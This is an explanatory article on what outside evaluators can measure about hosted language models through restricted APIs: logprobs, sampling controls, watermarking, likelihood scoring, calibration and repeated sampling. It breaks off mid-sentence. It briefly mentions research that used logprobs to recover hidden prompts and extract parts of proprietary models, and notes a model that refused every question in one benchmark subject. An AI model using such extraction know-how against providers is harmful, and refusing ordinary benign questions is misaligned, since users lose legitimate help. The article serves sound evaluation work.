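# Evaluating language models through black-box APIs: what can and cannot be verified without weights and logits

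## What an API returns and what a checkpoint would add

A large language model is a program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, given a prompt. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the prompt and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do and how it behaves, including how often its answers are right, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, whether it helps with dangerous requests, and whether last month's results still hold.

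Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with the hardware can download a checkpoint, which is a saved, fixed copy of the weights, and run it locally. Others, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their leading models, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends a prompt to an API endpoint, which is a network address for a named model, and receives the model's response. A hosted model is one that outsiders can reach only in this way. Its evaluators work from the final output of the model's computation, but many standard measurements need intermediate values.

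### One prompt, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". A tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Tokenizers differ between models, so per-token figures for two models may not be comparable. For example, the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can turn the same text into about 35% more tokens than its predecessor.

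The tokens then pass through the model's layers, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. At the end comes one logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it with a temperature T:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

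Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a three-token vocabulary might have logits of 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.982 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.665 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so serving software usually just takes the top token at that setting.

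A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, normally at T = 1. In the example, it is −0.143 for "Canberra" and −2.143 for "Sydney". The difference of 2 equals the difference between their logits. In general, a full set of logprobs preserves everything in the logits except a constant added to all of them. The logprob of a ten-token answer is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, each computed given the tokens before it.

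Next the software samples, or draws one token at random according to the probabilities. It may first shorten the list using top_k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, or top_p, which keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software adds the drawn token to the sequence and repeats the cycle, and the customer receives the tokens as text.

Providers can also change where the randomness in sampling comes from. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models sample each word using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of an ordinary random number generator. Someone with the key can later estimate whether Claude wrote a passage. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that in November 2026 the company added the watermark to three models already on sale. Anthropic reports no practical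 effect on quality, but its article does not discuss evaluators who repeat a prompt 100 times and count the answers, which assumes that the draws are independent.

Reasoning complicates the picture more. Many current models generate a stretch of reasoning before the visible answer, and the answer depends on it. If x is the prompt, r a possible piece of reasoning and y the answer, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

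A logprob attached to the answer gives the answer's probability only given the reasoning sampled in that run. A model can reason its way to "Sydney" and then assign "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, even if other runs would usually end in a different answer. Estimating the answer's overall probability, across all the reasoning the model might produce, takes many runs, even for someone who has the weights.

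### Three levels of access

A checkpoint gives an evaluator white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activations. The evaluator can read the token sequence, the activations at every layer, all the logits and any reasoning, and can set the temperature and the source of randomness. People disagree about how much of this access outside auditors of hosted models should get.

Black-box access means that an evaluator can only send inputs and read output text. The evaluator sees only the first input and the last output of the steps above, and cannot tell from one returned "Canberra" whether its probability was 0.5 or 0.999.

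Grey-box access is an intermediate level that adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, to black-box access. Typically the API returns the logprob of each token it generated and of a few runners-up at the same position, but not the activations or the remaining logits. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main endpoints, describes a logprobs option that covers only output tokens. After the model generates "Canberra", an evaluator can learn how probable it was, but they cannot submit a finished sentence and get the probability of each of its words. That would require prompt logprobs, which are logprobs for text the evaluator supplies.

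| Measurement | What the evaluator needs | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by generation: the model writes an answer and a grader marks it | Output text | Black-box |
| Perplexity: the exponential of the average negative logprob per token of a given text | Prompt logprobs for every token | Grey-box with prompt logprobs |
| Answer ranking: comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options | Prompt logprobs for each option; output logprobs can do if each option is a single token and all appear among the runners-up | Grey-box |
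| Calibration: whether answers given 80% probability are right 80% of the time | Probabilities of answers; repeated sampling or a confidence stated in words can stand in | Grey-box, or black-box with a substitute |
| Activation probing: training a small classifier to read a property off the activations | Activations | White-box |
| Fine-tuning tests: training the model further to see which behaviours appear or return | Weights, or a training service run by the provider | White-box, or a fine-tuning endpoint |

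The last row has an exception because a provider can fine-tune a model for a customer without handing over the weights. This service isn't available for every model, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

### The rest of the hosted system

The model is only one part of the system that produces an endpoint's response. With a checkpoint, an evaluator can run the model outside that system, with whatever instructions and software they choose.

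A system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the provider or whoever built the application, may precede the user's text. Changing it can change the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

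Providers may filter both prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When Anthropic's system declines a request, the API returns an ordinary success code with a refusal marker and the name of the policy area. Evaluation code that ignores the marker may score the refusal as a wrong answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra asynchronously for misalignment, and the monitoring systems raise alerts where needed.

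A request can be answered by a different model from the one the customer called. Anthropic lets customers choose to have refused requests re-run on another Claude model, which can be the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity refusals on Claude Opus 5. Chauvin and colleagues also list things a provider might do without telling customers, such as switching to lighter models at peak hours or serving a quantised version, with weights stored at lower numerical precision, to save money. They do not show that any particular company has done these things.

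The reasoning text is often missing as well. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, the "thinking" sections of a response are empty by default, though a setting returns summaries. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safeguards may decline a request that pushes the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer.

Numerical precision (the number of bits per weight) and the serving setup (the processors and the versions of the low-level code) are the least visible details. Changing any of these can shift the logits slightly. OpenAI's endpoint reference directs users to a response field called system_fingerprint to monitor backend changes. A new value indicates that something in the backend changed but doesn't identify the change.

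### What providers expose in late 2026

Support for sampling controls and logprobs has shrunk with recent model generations.

| Models | Custom temperature and top_p | Logprobs of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | Error | No option in the migration guide |
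| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Not returned |
| xAI models (late 2025) | Not surveyed | Returned |
| DeepSeek models (late 2025) | Not surveyed | Returned |

OpenAI ties these controls to reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and logprobs from any request whose effort is not `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no `none` setting, so requests to them cannot use any of the three parameters.

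The evidence for GPT-5.4 is weaker because it comes from customers. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got logprobs from GPT-5.4, though for a time requests for two or more runners-up per token returned a server error. The only request shown in full went to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off. Another poster quotes the error that other GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." These reports are consistent with GPT-5.4 returning logprobs only when reasoning was off, but nobody in the thread tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning both on and off. The poster who quoted the error also reports that the API used to reject every top_p value except 0.98. If so, the evaluator's samples came from a slightly truncated distribution.

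Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API returns an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model launched in October 2026, can return the same error. Anthropic has also withdrawn prefill, which let a user write the opening words of the model's reply. Prefill was useful for evaluation because after an opening such as "The answer is (", the next token is almost certain to be an answer letter.

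Google restricted control over sampling in stages. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommends leaving the sampling parameters alone on all Gemini 3 models. The next release ignores custom values of temperature, top_k and top_p, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Google also removed access to logprobs. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models, reported that logprobs had worked the day before but now produced an error on two Gemini 3 preview models. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. This answer comes from a forum, not documentation, but it matches what users saw. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from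 the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

For an evaluator, an ignored parameter is worse than an error. A script that requests temperature 0 from Gemini 3.6 Flash gets a normal-looking answer sampled at whatever temperature Google has chosen, so the published method section will be wrong. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, makes the same point about applications in a blog post on Google's change, noting that requests still succeed even though developers no longer control the sampling. Intermediaries can create this problem even when the provider's own API returns an error. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, silently drops sampling parameters for Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic's API would reject.

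The broadest count of logprob support also comes from OpenRouter. In late 2025, Chauvin and colleagues listed all 813 endpoints on the gateway and sent each the single letter "x", asking for one token back. They got a correct response from 710, and many of the failures were rate limits. When they repeated the request to those 710 with logprobs switched on, 164 (23%) returned them. Endpoints run by Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 logprobs per token, xAI's returned 8, and the rest returned 20.

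All the xAI models available on the gateway were among the 164, as were several OpenAI models and many open-weight ones, including DeepSeek's. The observations of xAI and DeepSeek are a year old, and either company may have changed its interface since. A change at DeepSeek would matter less, since an evaluator can download its open-weight models and read every logit. The 23% is a share of endpoints, not of use, and an open-weight model that six companies host can count six times. It also includes some OpenAI models that are being retired, such as GPT-4.1, which returned logprobs in the survey and which OpenAI has announced will shut down on 14 January 2027.

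### Reasons, stated and inferred

The companies have explained little of this. Anthropic comes closest, with a migration guide that recommends steering the model through prompting and adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. That reasonably answers customers who wanted determinism, but it does not explain why Anthropic removed the control for everyone else, including evaluators who raise the temperature to collect varied answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists the unsupported parameters without giving a reason. The forum reply about Gemini gives none either, which is odd because Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* had promoted logprobs as a way to see into the model's choices. One user guessed that the models were moving from preview to production.

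To outsiders, security is the most obvious reason for a company to withhold logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues point to research that used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and to extract parts of a proprietary model, including one of its layers. A company that has seen those results has good grounds to withhold logprobs, but this motive is an inference, since none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google documents above gives it as the reason.

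The stated reason for the watermark is compliance with the EU AI Act. The watermark may be related to the fixed sampling settings, because Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still accepts custom values, might not carry the watermark when a request sets them. But Opus 4.7 dropped the sampling parameters before Anthropic announced the watermark, and the company has not linked the two.

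## Scoring text without token probabilities

Many standard benchmarks measure the probability a model assigns to a supplied text, rather than evaluating text the model generates. This requires prompt logprobs, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not return for their current leading models. Evaluators of those models must use other measurements, which often give different results.

### Log-likelihood, perplexity and bits per byte

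The basic quantity is the log-likelihood of a text y, made up of tokens y_1 to y_T, after a context x:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A model computes a next-token distribution at every position of its input, so one pass over x and y together yields all T terms without sampling.

Many evaluators run such tests with lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program that provides hundreds of benchmarks through one interface. Its *LM Base Class* page defines three requests that a benchmark can make. `loglikelihood` returns the summed logprob of a supplied continuation and whether the model would have produced it by always taking the top token. `loglikelihood_rolling` scores a whole document. `generate_until` has the model write until it reaches a stopping sequence. The documentation recommends that benchmark authors use `loglikelihood` whenever possible,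 but only `generate_until` works with black-box access.

Perplexity turns the log-likelihood of a document into an average per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but perplexity also depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits the text into. Suppose two models both give a 1,000-byte article a log-likelihood of −600, but one tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 270. The perplexities are exp(600/200) = 20.1 and exp(600/270) = 9.2, so the second model looks far better even though both gave the article the same probability.

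Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, B, which is the same for every model:

$$\mathrm{BPB}(y)=-\frac{\log P(y)}{B\,\ln 2}$$

Both models score 600/(1,000 × 0.693) = 0.87. How the harness splits long documents can still affect the comparison. When a document is longer than the model's context window (the most text the model can take in at once), the harness cuts the document into chunks, and the first tokens of a new chunk have little context before them. In the documentation's example, which uses a ten-token document and a four-token window, the model has to predict the fifth token from the fourth alone. A model with a longer window can therefore get a better score partly because the harness made fewer cuts.

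### Ranking answers by likelihood

Multiple-choice benchmarks also use logprobs. HellaSwag gives the beginning of an everyday scene and four possible endings, and ARC consists of school science questions. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes how the evaluator appends each option to the question in turn, sums the logprobs of the option's tokens only, and takes the option with the highest sum as the model's answer. NVIDIA recommends the method especially for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may not keep to an answer format.

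Every extra token adds another negative number, so the plain sum favours short options. Two common corrections divide by the option's length in tokens, T_y, or in bytes, B_y:

$$s_{\text{sum}}=\log P(y\mid x),\qquad s_{\text{token}}=\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{T_y},\qquad s_{\text{byte}}=\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{B_y}$$

Suppose one answer option has two tokens, 10 bytes and a summed log-probability of −3.0, and another has six tokens, 30 bytes and a sum of −4.8. The short option has the higher sum, but the long option scores higher per token (−0.8 against −1.5) and per byte (−0.16 against −0.30). Evaluators often report HellaSwag and ARC accuracy with and without length normalisation, and an accuracy figure published without its scoring rule is hard to compare with others.

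### Channel scoring

All of these rules use the probability of the answer given the input. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, turned this round and scored the input given the label. The idea comes from older machine translation systems, and it rests on Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The probability of the input, P(x), is the same for every label y. If the labels are also equally likely beforehand, as Min and colleagues assume, they can be ranked by P(x|y) alone. Min and colleagues compared this "channel" rule with the direct rule, P(y|x), and with a corrected direct rule that divides P(y|x) by P(y|null), the label's probability after an empty input. The correction compensates for labels that score high just because they are common phrases.

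In this example with invented numbers, the input is the film review "I checked my watch twice." and the labels are "It was great." and "It was terrible."

| Quantity | "It was great." | "It was terrible." | Label selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: label given review | 0.010 | 0.006 | great |
| Label given empty input | 0.020 | 0.004 | (used for the correction) |
| Corrected direct: first row divided by second | 0.5 | 1.5 | terrible |
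| Channel: review given label | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | terrible |

The review is three times as probable after "It was terrible." as after "It was great." The direct rule still picks "It was great." because that phrase is five times as common. Whether this is a mistake depends on the task. If five in six reviews really were favourable, the evaluator would want to keep some of that advantage, but how often a phrase occurs in training text is a poor guide to how often a class occurs in a dataset. The corrected and channel rules agree here because the invented numbers follow Bayes' rule exactly. A real model's probabilities for text in two different orders may not, so the two rules can disagree.

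To run the example, an API would have to support these requests, each asking for logprobs of the submitted text and for no new tokens:

| Rule | Text submitted | Logprobs needed | Requests for two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Review, then label | Label tokens | 2 |
| Corrected direct | Review, then label; empty input, then label | Label tokens | 4 |
| Channel | Label, then review | Review tokens | 2 |

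OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for text the user supplied. A user's post on the company's developer forum, *Possible bug?*, shows a call to an older model, text-davinci-003, with `echo=True` to return the prompt, `max_tokens=0` to generate nothing, and `logprobs=0` to get the logprob of each prompt token without alternative tokens. The evaluator then has to work out which logprobs belong to the label. NVIDIA's procedure does this by running the model's tokenizer locally, so the evaluator needs the tokenizer too.

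Min and colleagues tested the rules with GPT-2 Large, an open-weight model from 2019, on eleven classification datasets. With no labelled examples in the prompt, average accuracy was 43.5% for the direct rule, 50.5% for the corrected rule and 52.0% for the channel rule. With 16 labelled examples placed in the prompt one after another, it was 38.5%, 48.8% and 58.9%. Scoring with one example at a time and multiplying the results raised the corrected rule to 55.8%, 3.1 points below the best channel result. Min and colleagues repeated the tests with different label wordings and different sets of examples, and in the worst of these runs the channel rule's lead was larger, at 7.2 points. However, on TREC, where the task is to identify the type of answer a question calls for, the direct rule scored higher without examples, at 38.7% against 30.5% for the channel rule. These results may not carry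 over to much larger models that have had instruction training, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the leading hosted models.

### How the interface closed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that it would label its Completions API "legacy" and had no plans to release new models publicly through it. The Completions API continues any text the user submits, while its successor, Chat Completions, takes a list of messages and returns a reply. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, note that in October 2023 OpenAI also stopped returning logprobs for echoed prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model on the older API.

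Two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, kept the feature. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled both, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to shut down on 28 September 2026, and by November it no longer listed any of the three among upcoming shutdowns. Chat models can't be used instead, because an OpenAI chat model returns an error if a request contains `echo`, according to *Text completion* in the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers' APIs a common interface.

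Evaluation software fails at the same point. The lm-evaluation-harness *API Model Backend* page states that log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks work only on completion endpoints. In *Loglikelihood is not supported*, the user arulp18 tried to run GLUE, an older set of language tests, and got the message "Loglikelihood is not supported for chat completions." After the user switched the task setting to `generate_until`, the program ran but returned only 0.0 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are acceptable English. The harness was probably comparing free text with a label and had no parser to connect them. If so, the score does not show that the answers were unrelated to the truth, which is what 0.0 ordinarily means for CoLA's metric, a correlation. The model named in the user's settings, a version of DeepSeek-R1, has public weights, so the user could have solved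 the problem by running it behind a completion endpoint, but users cannot do this with a closed model.

Some endpoints still return logprobs for generated tokens, but these do not solve the problem because the evaluator does not choose the text that is scored. They can sometimes substitute for the direct rule when the labels are single tokens, but not for the channel rule. In the example above, the model would have to generate "I checked my watch twice." after "It was terrible.", which it would do about once in 170 million attempts. Repeated sampling can estimate probabilities only for text that the model produces reasonably often.

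### Generated answers and how to read them

Without token probabilities, evaluators usually let the model answer a multiple-choice question in text and have a program identify which option it chose. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how often this gives the same answer as a common likelihood method, which picks the option letter with the highest logprob as the first token of the reply. They gave six open-weight chat models 414 survey questions on public issues from the OpinionQA dataset, along with MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders.

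On the survey questions, the two methods gave different answers in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Some replies began with "Sure" or a similar phrase, and others were refusals.

| Model | Questions on which the methods disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
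| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The first-token method gave every model a lower score, by 7.4 points for Llama 2 13B. That difference is enough to change the rankings on a leaderboard that mixes the two methods. The methods can also give many different answers even when their average scores are similar. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracies are less than a point apart, but they disagree on about one question in seven.

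First-token scores were also easier to distort. When the survey prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. The text answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, text answers were more consistent than first-token answers for five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reached a similar conclusion after further tests with altered prompts. It found the two methods equally robust only for a Mistral model, the one model whose first tokens matched its text.

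If an endpoint returns logprobs for output tokens, an evaluator could use them to reconstruct the first-token method, but that method can misrepresent a chat model's reply. Wang and colleagues did not test the method used for HellaSwag, which scores every token of each option, but they call for similar comparisons of it.

Parsing the text also introduces errors. On replies to the survey questions, simple string matching identified the chosen option correctly only 55% of the time. Mistral 7B v0.2 was correct 72% of the time when given four examples of the task, 96% after training on 80 hand-labelled replies, and 99% after training on 1,000. Newer models probably keep to a requested format better than the models that wrote these replies, but an evaluator can check a parser only by reading a sample of replies. A parser also needs categories for refusals and for replies cut off before the answer.

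In many cases there is a strong argument for scoring generated text rather than token probabilities, even when the evaluator has the weights. Users receive text, and a high probability for the right letter doesn't help them if the model then writes something else. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its text score there was zero, while the first-token method still gave it a score as if it had answered. An evaluator who wants to know what information the weights contain may prefer the first-token score, but one who wants to know how the product performs should use the text score.

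Likelihood scoring is less suitable for reasoning models because it normally measures the probability of an answer directly after the question, skipping the reasoning that the model would have generated first. In mathematics and programming, evaluators usually check a final answer or run the code, so losing prompt logprobs changes little.

A generated answer can only be scored as right or wrong, whereas a likelihood comparison also gives the margin between the correct answer and the alternatives. A small improvement can change these margins before it changes any answer. Almost all published HellaSwag and ARC scores for base models come from likelihood ranking, so a hosted model's score from generated answers is not directly comparable with them.

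### Asking for a judgement

Some likelihood tests are not naturally posed as questions. For instance, a linguist can test whether a model has learned English verb agreement by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Without prompt logprobs, the obvious replacement is to ask the model which sentence is better.

Hu and Levy tested whether such questions give the same results as the probabilities. They used six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's older completion models. There were four tasks:

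- predicting the last word of a sentence (384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news articles)
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" (395 pairs)
- judging whether a single sentence is good English (735 pairs of sentences, taken one sentence at a time)
- choosing the better sentence when both are in the prompt (the same 735 pairs)

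For each task they compared a direct probability measurement with three ways of putting the question in words.

Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked best, with exceptions such as the two larger OpenAI models on one wording of the archer task. The correlation between the models' responses and the direct probabilities weakened as the task and its prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. Models did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged one alone, so evaluators who have to rely on prompts should ask for a comparison.

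Hu and Levy conclude that failing such a question does not show that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge, because the question also tests whether the model can report on what it has learned. They still see a use for prompting, since it can pose questions that would be hard to express as a comparison of probabilities. In a counterexample from their preliminary tests in Mandarin Chinese, one OpenAI model chose the better of two sentences with an accuracy of about 0.6 by direct measurement and 0.8 by prompting, perhaps because the prompts gave it some Chinese text to start from.

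The experiment may understate how much a black-box evaluator loses, because even in the question conditions, Hu and Levy read the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No". A black-box evaluator sees only the word the model produced. However, all six models are old and none is a chat model. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's API did not return token probabilities for them, so the study cannot show how well today's hosted models report on their own language.

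### Stated confidence

An evaluator may also want to measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With logprobs, the evaluator can compute confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often using their geometric mean to adjust for length. If the API doesn't return logprobs, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out the three usual measures, which need only a confidence p_i and a mark y_i (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each of N answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

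$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and mark:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence ranks them no better than chance.

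Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It outputs 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, and outputs 60% on the other 40 and gets 26 right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, its Brier score is 0.218, and its AUROC is 0.56 if ties count as half. Another model with the same 71 right answers could output 71% confidence every time and have an ECE of 0, though its confidence would be useless for spotting mistakes. Its AUROC of 0.5 would show this, so ECE should never be reported alone.

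Calibration can be measured without weights when a model states its confidence in the text, but developers seldom publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They point out that users and automated systems usually see only the text, so stated confidence is worth measuring in its own right. However, stated confidence changes with the wording of the request, and poor calibration can mean either that the model has no useful signal of its own uncertainty or that it fails to put that signal into words.

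*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses three ways of asking a model for probabilities: a single number next to its answer, two candidate answers with a probability each, and a full set of candidates whose probabilities must add up to 1. On open-ended questions, the full set includes "None of the above" for the remaining probability. A single number lets the model focus on the answer it has already given, while a full set forces it to leave some probability for the alternatives.

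The most recent comparisons of models' stated confidence with token probabilities have mixed results. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes stated confidence as often poorly calibrated, and cites a 2025 finding that it is usually less well calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning. This is a concern for hosted models because the leading ones have been trained this way and their endpoints mostly withhold token probabilities.

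Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show why earlier studies reached conflicting results. They tested five open-weight models on four question-answering datasets, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring the answer's token probability. One version used the bare question, and another used the full prompt the model had originally answered, which asked for a guess and a confidence.

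| Confidence measure (average of 20 combinations) | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. The average ECE hardly changed because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The mean token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so the same answers went from looking underconfident to looking overconfident. Under each metric, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than the statistical uncertainty. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

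Logprobs would therefore not give an evaluator a single true confidence to compare with the stated one. But Kim and Kang also found a weakness in stated confidence that did not involve logprobs. When they supplied an answer and asked the model only for a probability, the number barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It also varied with how they wrote a correct answer, and tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

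Developers can train models to state better-calibrated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. The evaluator samples several answers, takes the most common one, and averages the confidence stated with it. With this procedure, CalibSFT cuts expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.62 to 9.67 (out of 100) on questions similar to the training data, and from 30.53 to 18.19 on unfamiliar ones. Outsiders usually cannot train a hosted model this way, but they can measure the effect of such training.

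What an outsider can do is correct the numbers afterwards. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports large improvements on mathematical questions from two old statistical methods. One of them, Platt scaling, fits two constants a and b on questions with known answers and replaces each confidence score c with

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

The study applies the correction to token probabilities, but the formula works for any score, including a stated percentage. If a is positive, the correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can reduce ECE but cannot improve AUROC. To fit it, the evaluator needs a set of questions with graded answers, similar to the questions that matter, and has to fit it again whenever the provider changes the model.

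## Recovering probabilities through a restricted interface

An evaluator whose endpoint returns only text can still estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting. If k of n responses contain the token or answer of interest, the estimate of its probability p is k/n. A single response is a yes-or-no draw with variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the standard error is

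$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rare output, what matters is the error relative to p. Dividing by p and solving for n gives the number of samples needed for a relative error r:

$$n=\frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating a probability of 0.5 to within a relative error of 10% takes 100 samples, while estimating a probability of 0.001 takes 99,900. If the output never appears in n samples, the evaluator can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 3/n.

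Whole sentences are usually too improbable for their probabilities to be estimated by repeated sampling. A 20-token sentence with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so at a million requests a second it would appear about once in three million years.

Estimating a sentence's probability takes fewer samples if the endpoint lets the evaluator supply the start of the response, because the evaluator can then estimate one token at a time. Estimating a token with probability 0.1 to within 10% relative error takes 900 samples, so 20 such tokens take 18,000, and the errors compound to about 45%. Real sentences contain some tokens much rarer than the average, and those would require most of the samples. Anthropic has withdrawn the option to supply the start of a response, as described earlier. Pasting the opening words into the user's message and asking for a continuation is a poor replacement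 because the model then also responds to the request.

Crude probability estimates are sometimes enough. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether one model derives from another. Its text-only version draws at most 16 continuations for each of 3 million short passages. Sixteen draws provide almost no information about a single passage, but the test needs only a rough ranking of probabilities across all of them, and it gave p-values of 0.00016 or lower.

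### Working with the top few logprobs

Endpoints that return logprobs usually give them only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. A missing token can't be more probable than the last token on the list, and its probability can't exceed the total left over. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the leftover probability to a single "other" token. This makes the probabilities add up to 1 but slightly underestimates entropy, a measure of how spread out they are.

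*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) has models answer with numbers and adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens. If the total is below 0.90, the study excludes that case from analyses that need the full distribution. Some tokenizers split "23" into two tokens, so the study multiplies the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" given "2". It counts "2" as the number two only if the response ends there.

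### The logit-bias method

Some APIs have accepted a logit bias, a number b that the software adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Customers use it to favour or block particular words. It multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so if the token's probability rises from p to q, then

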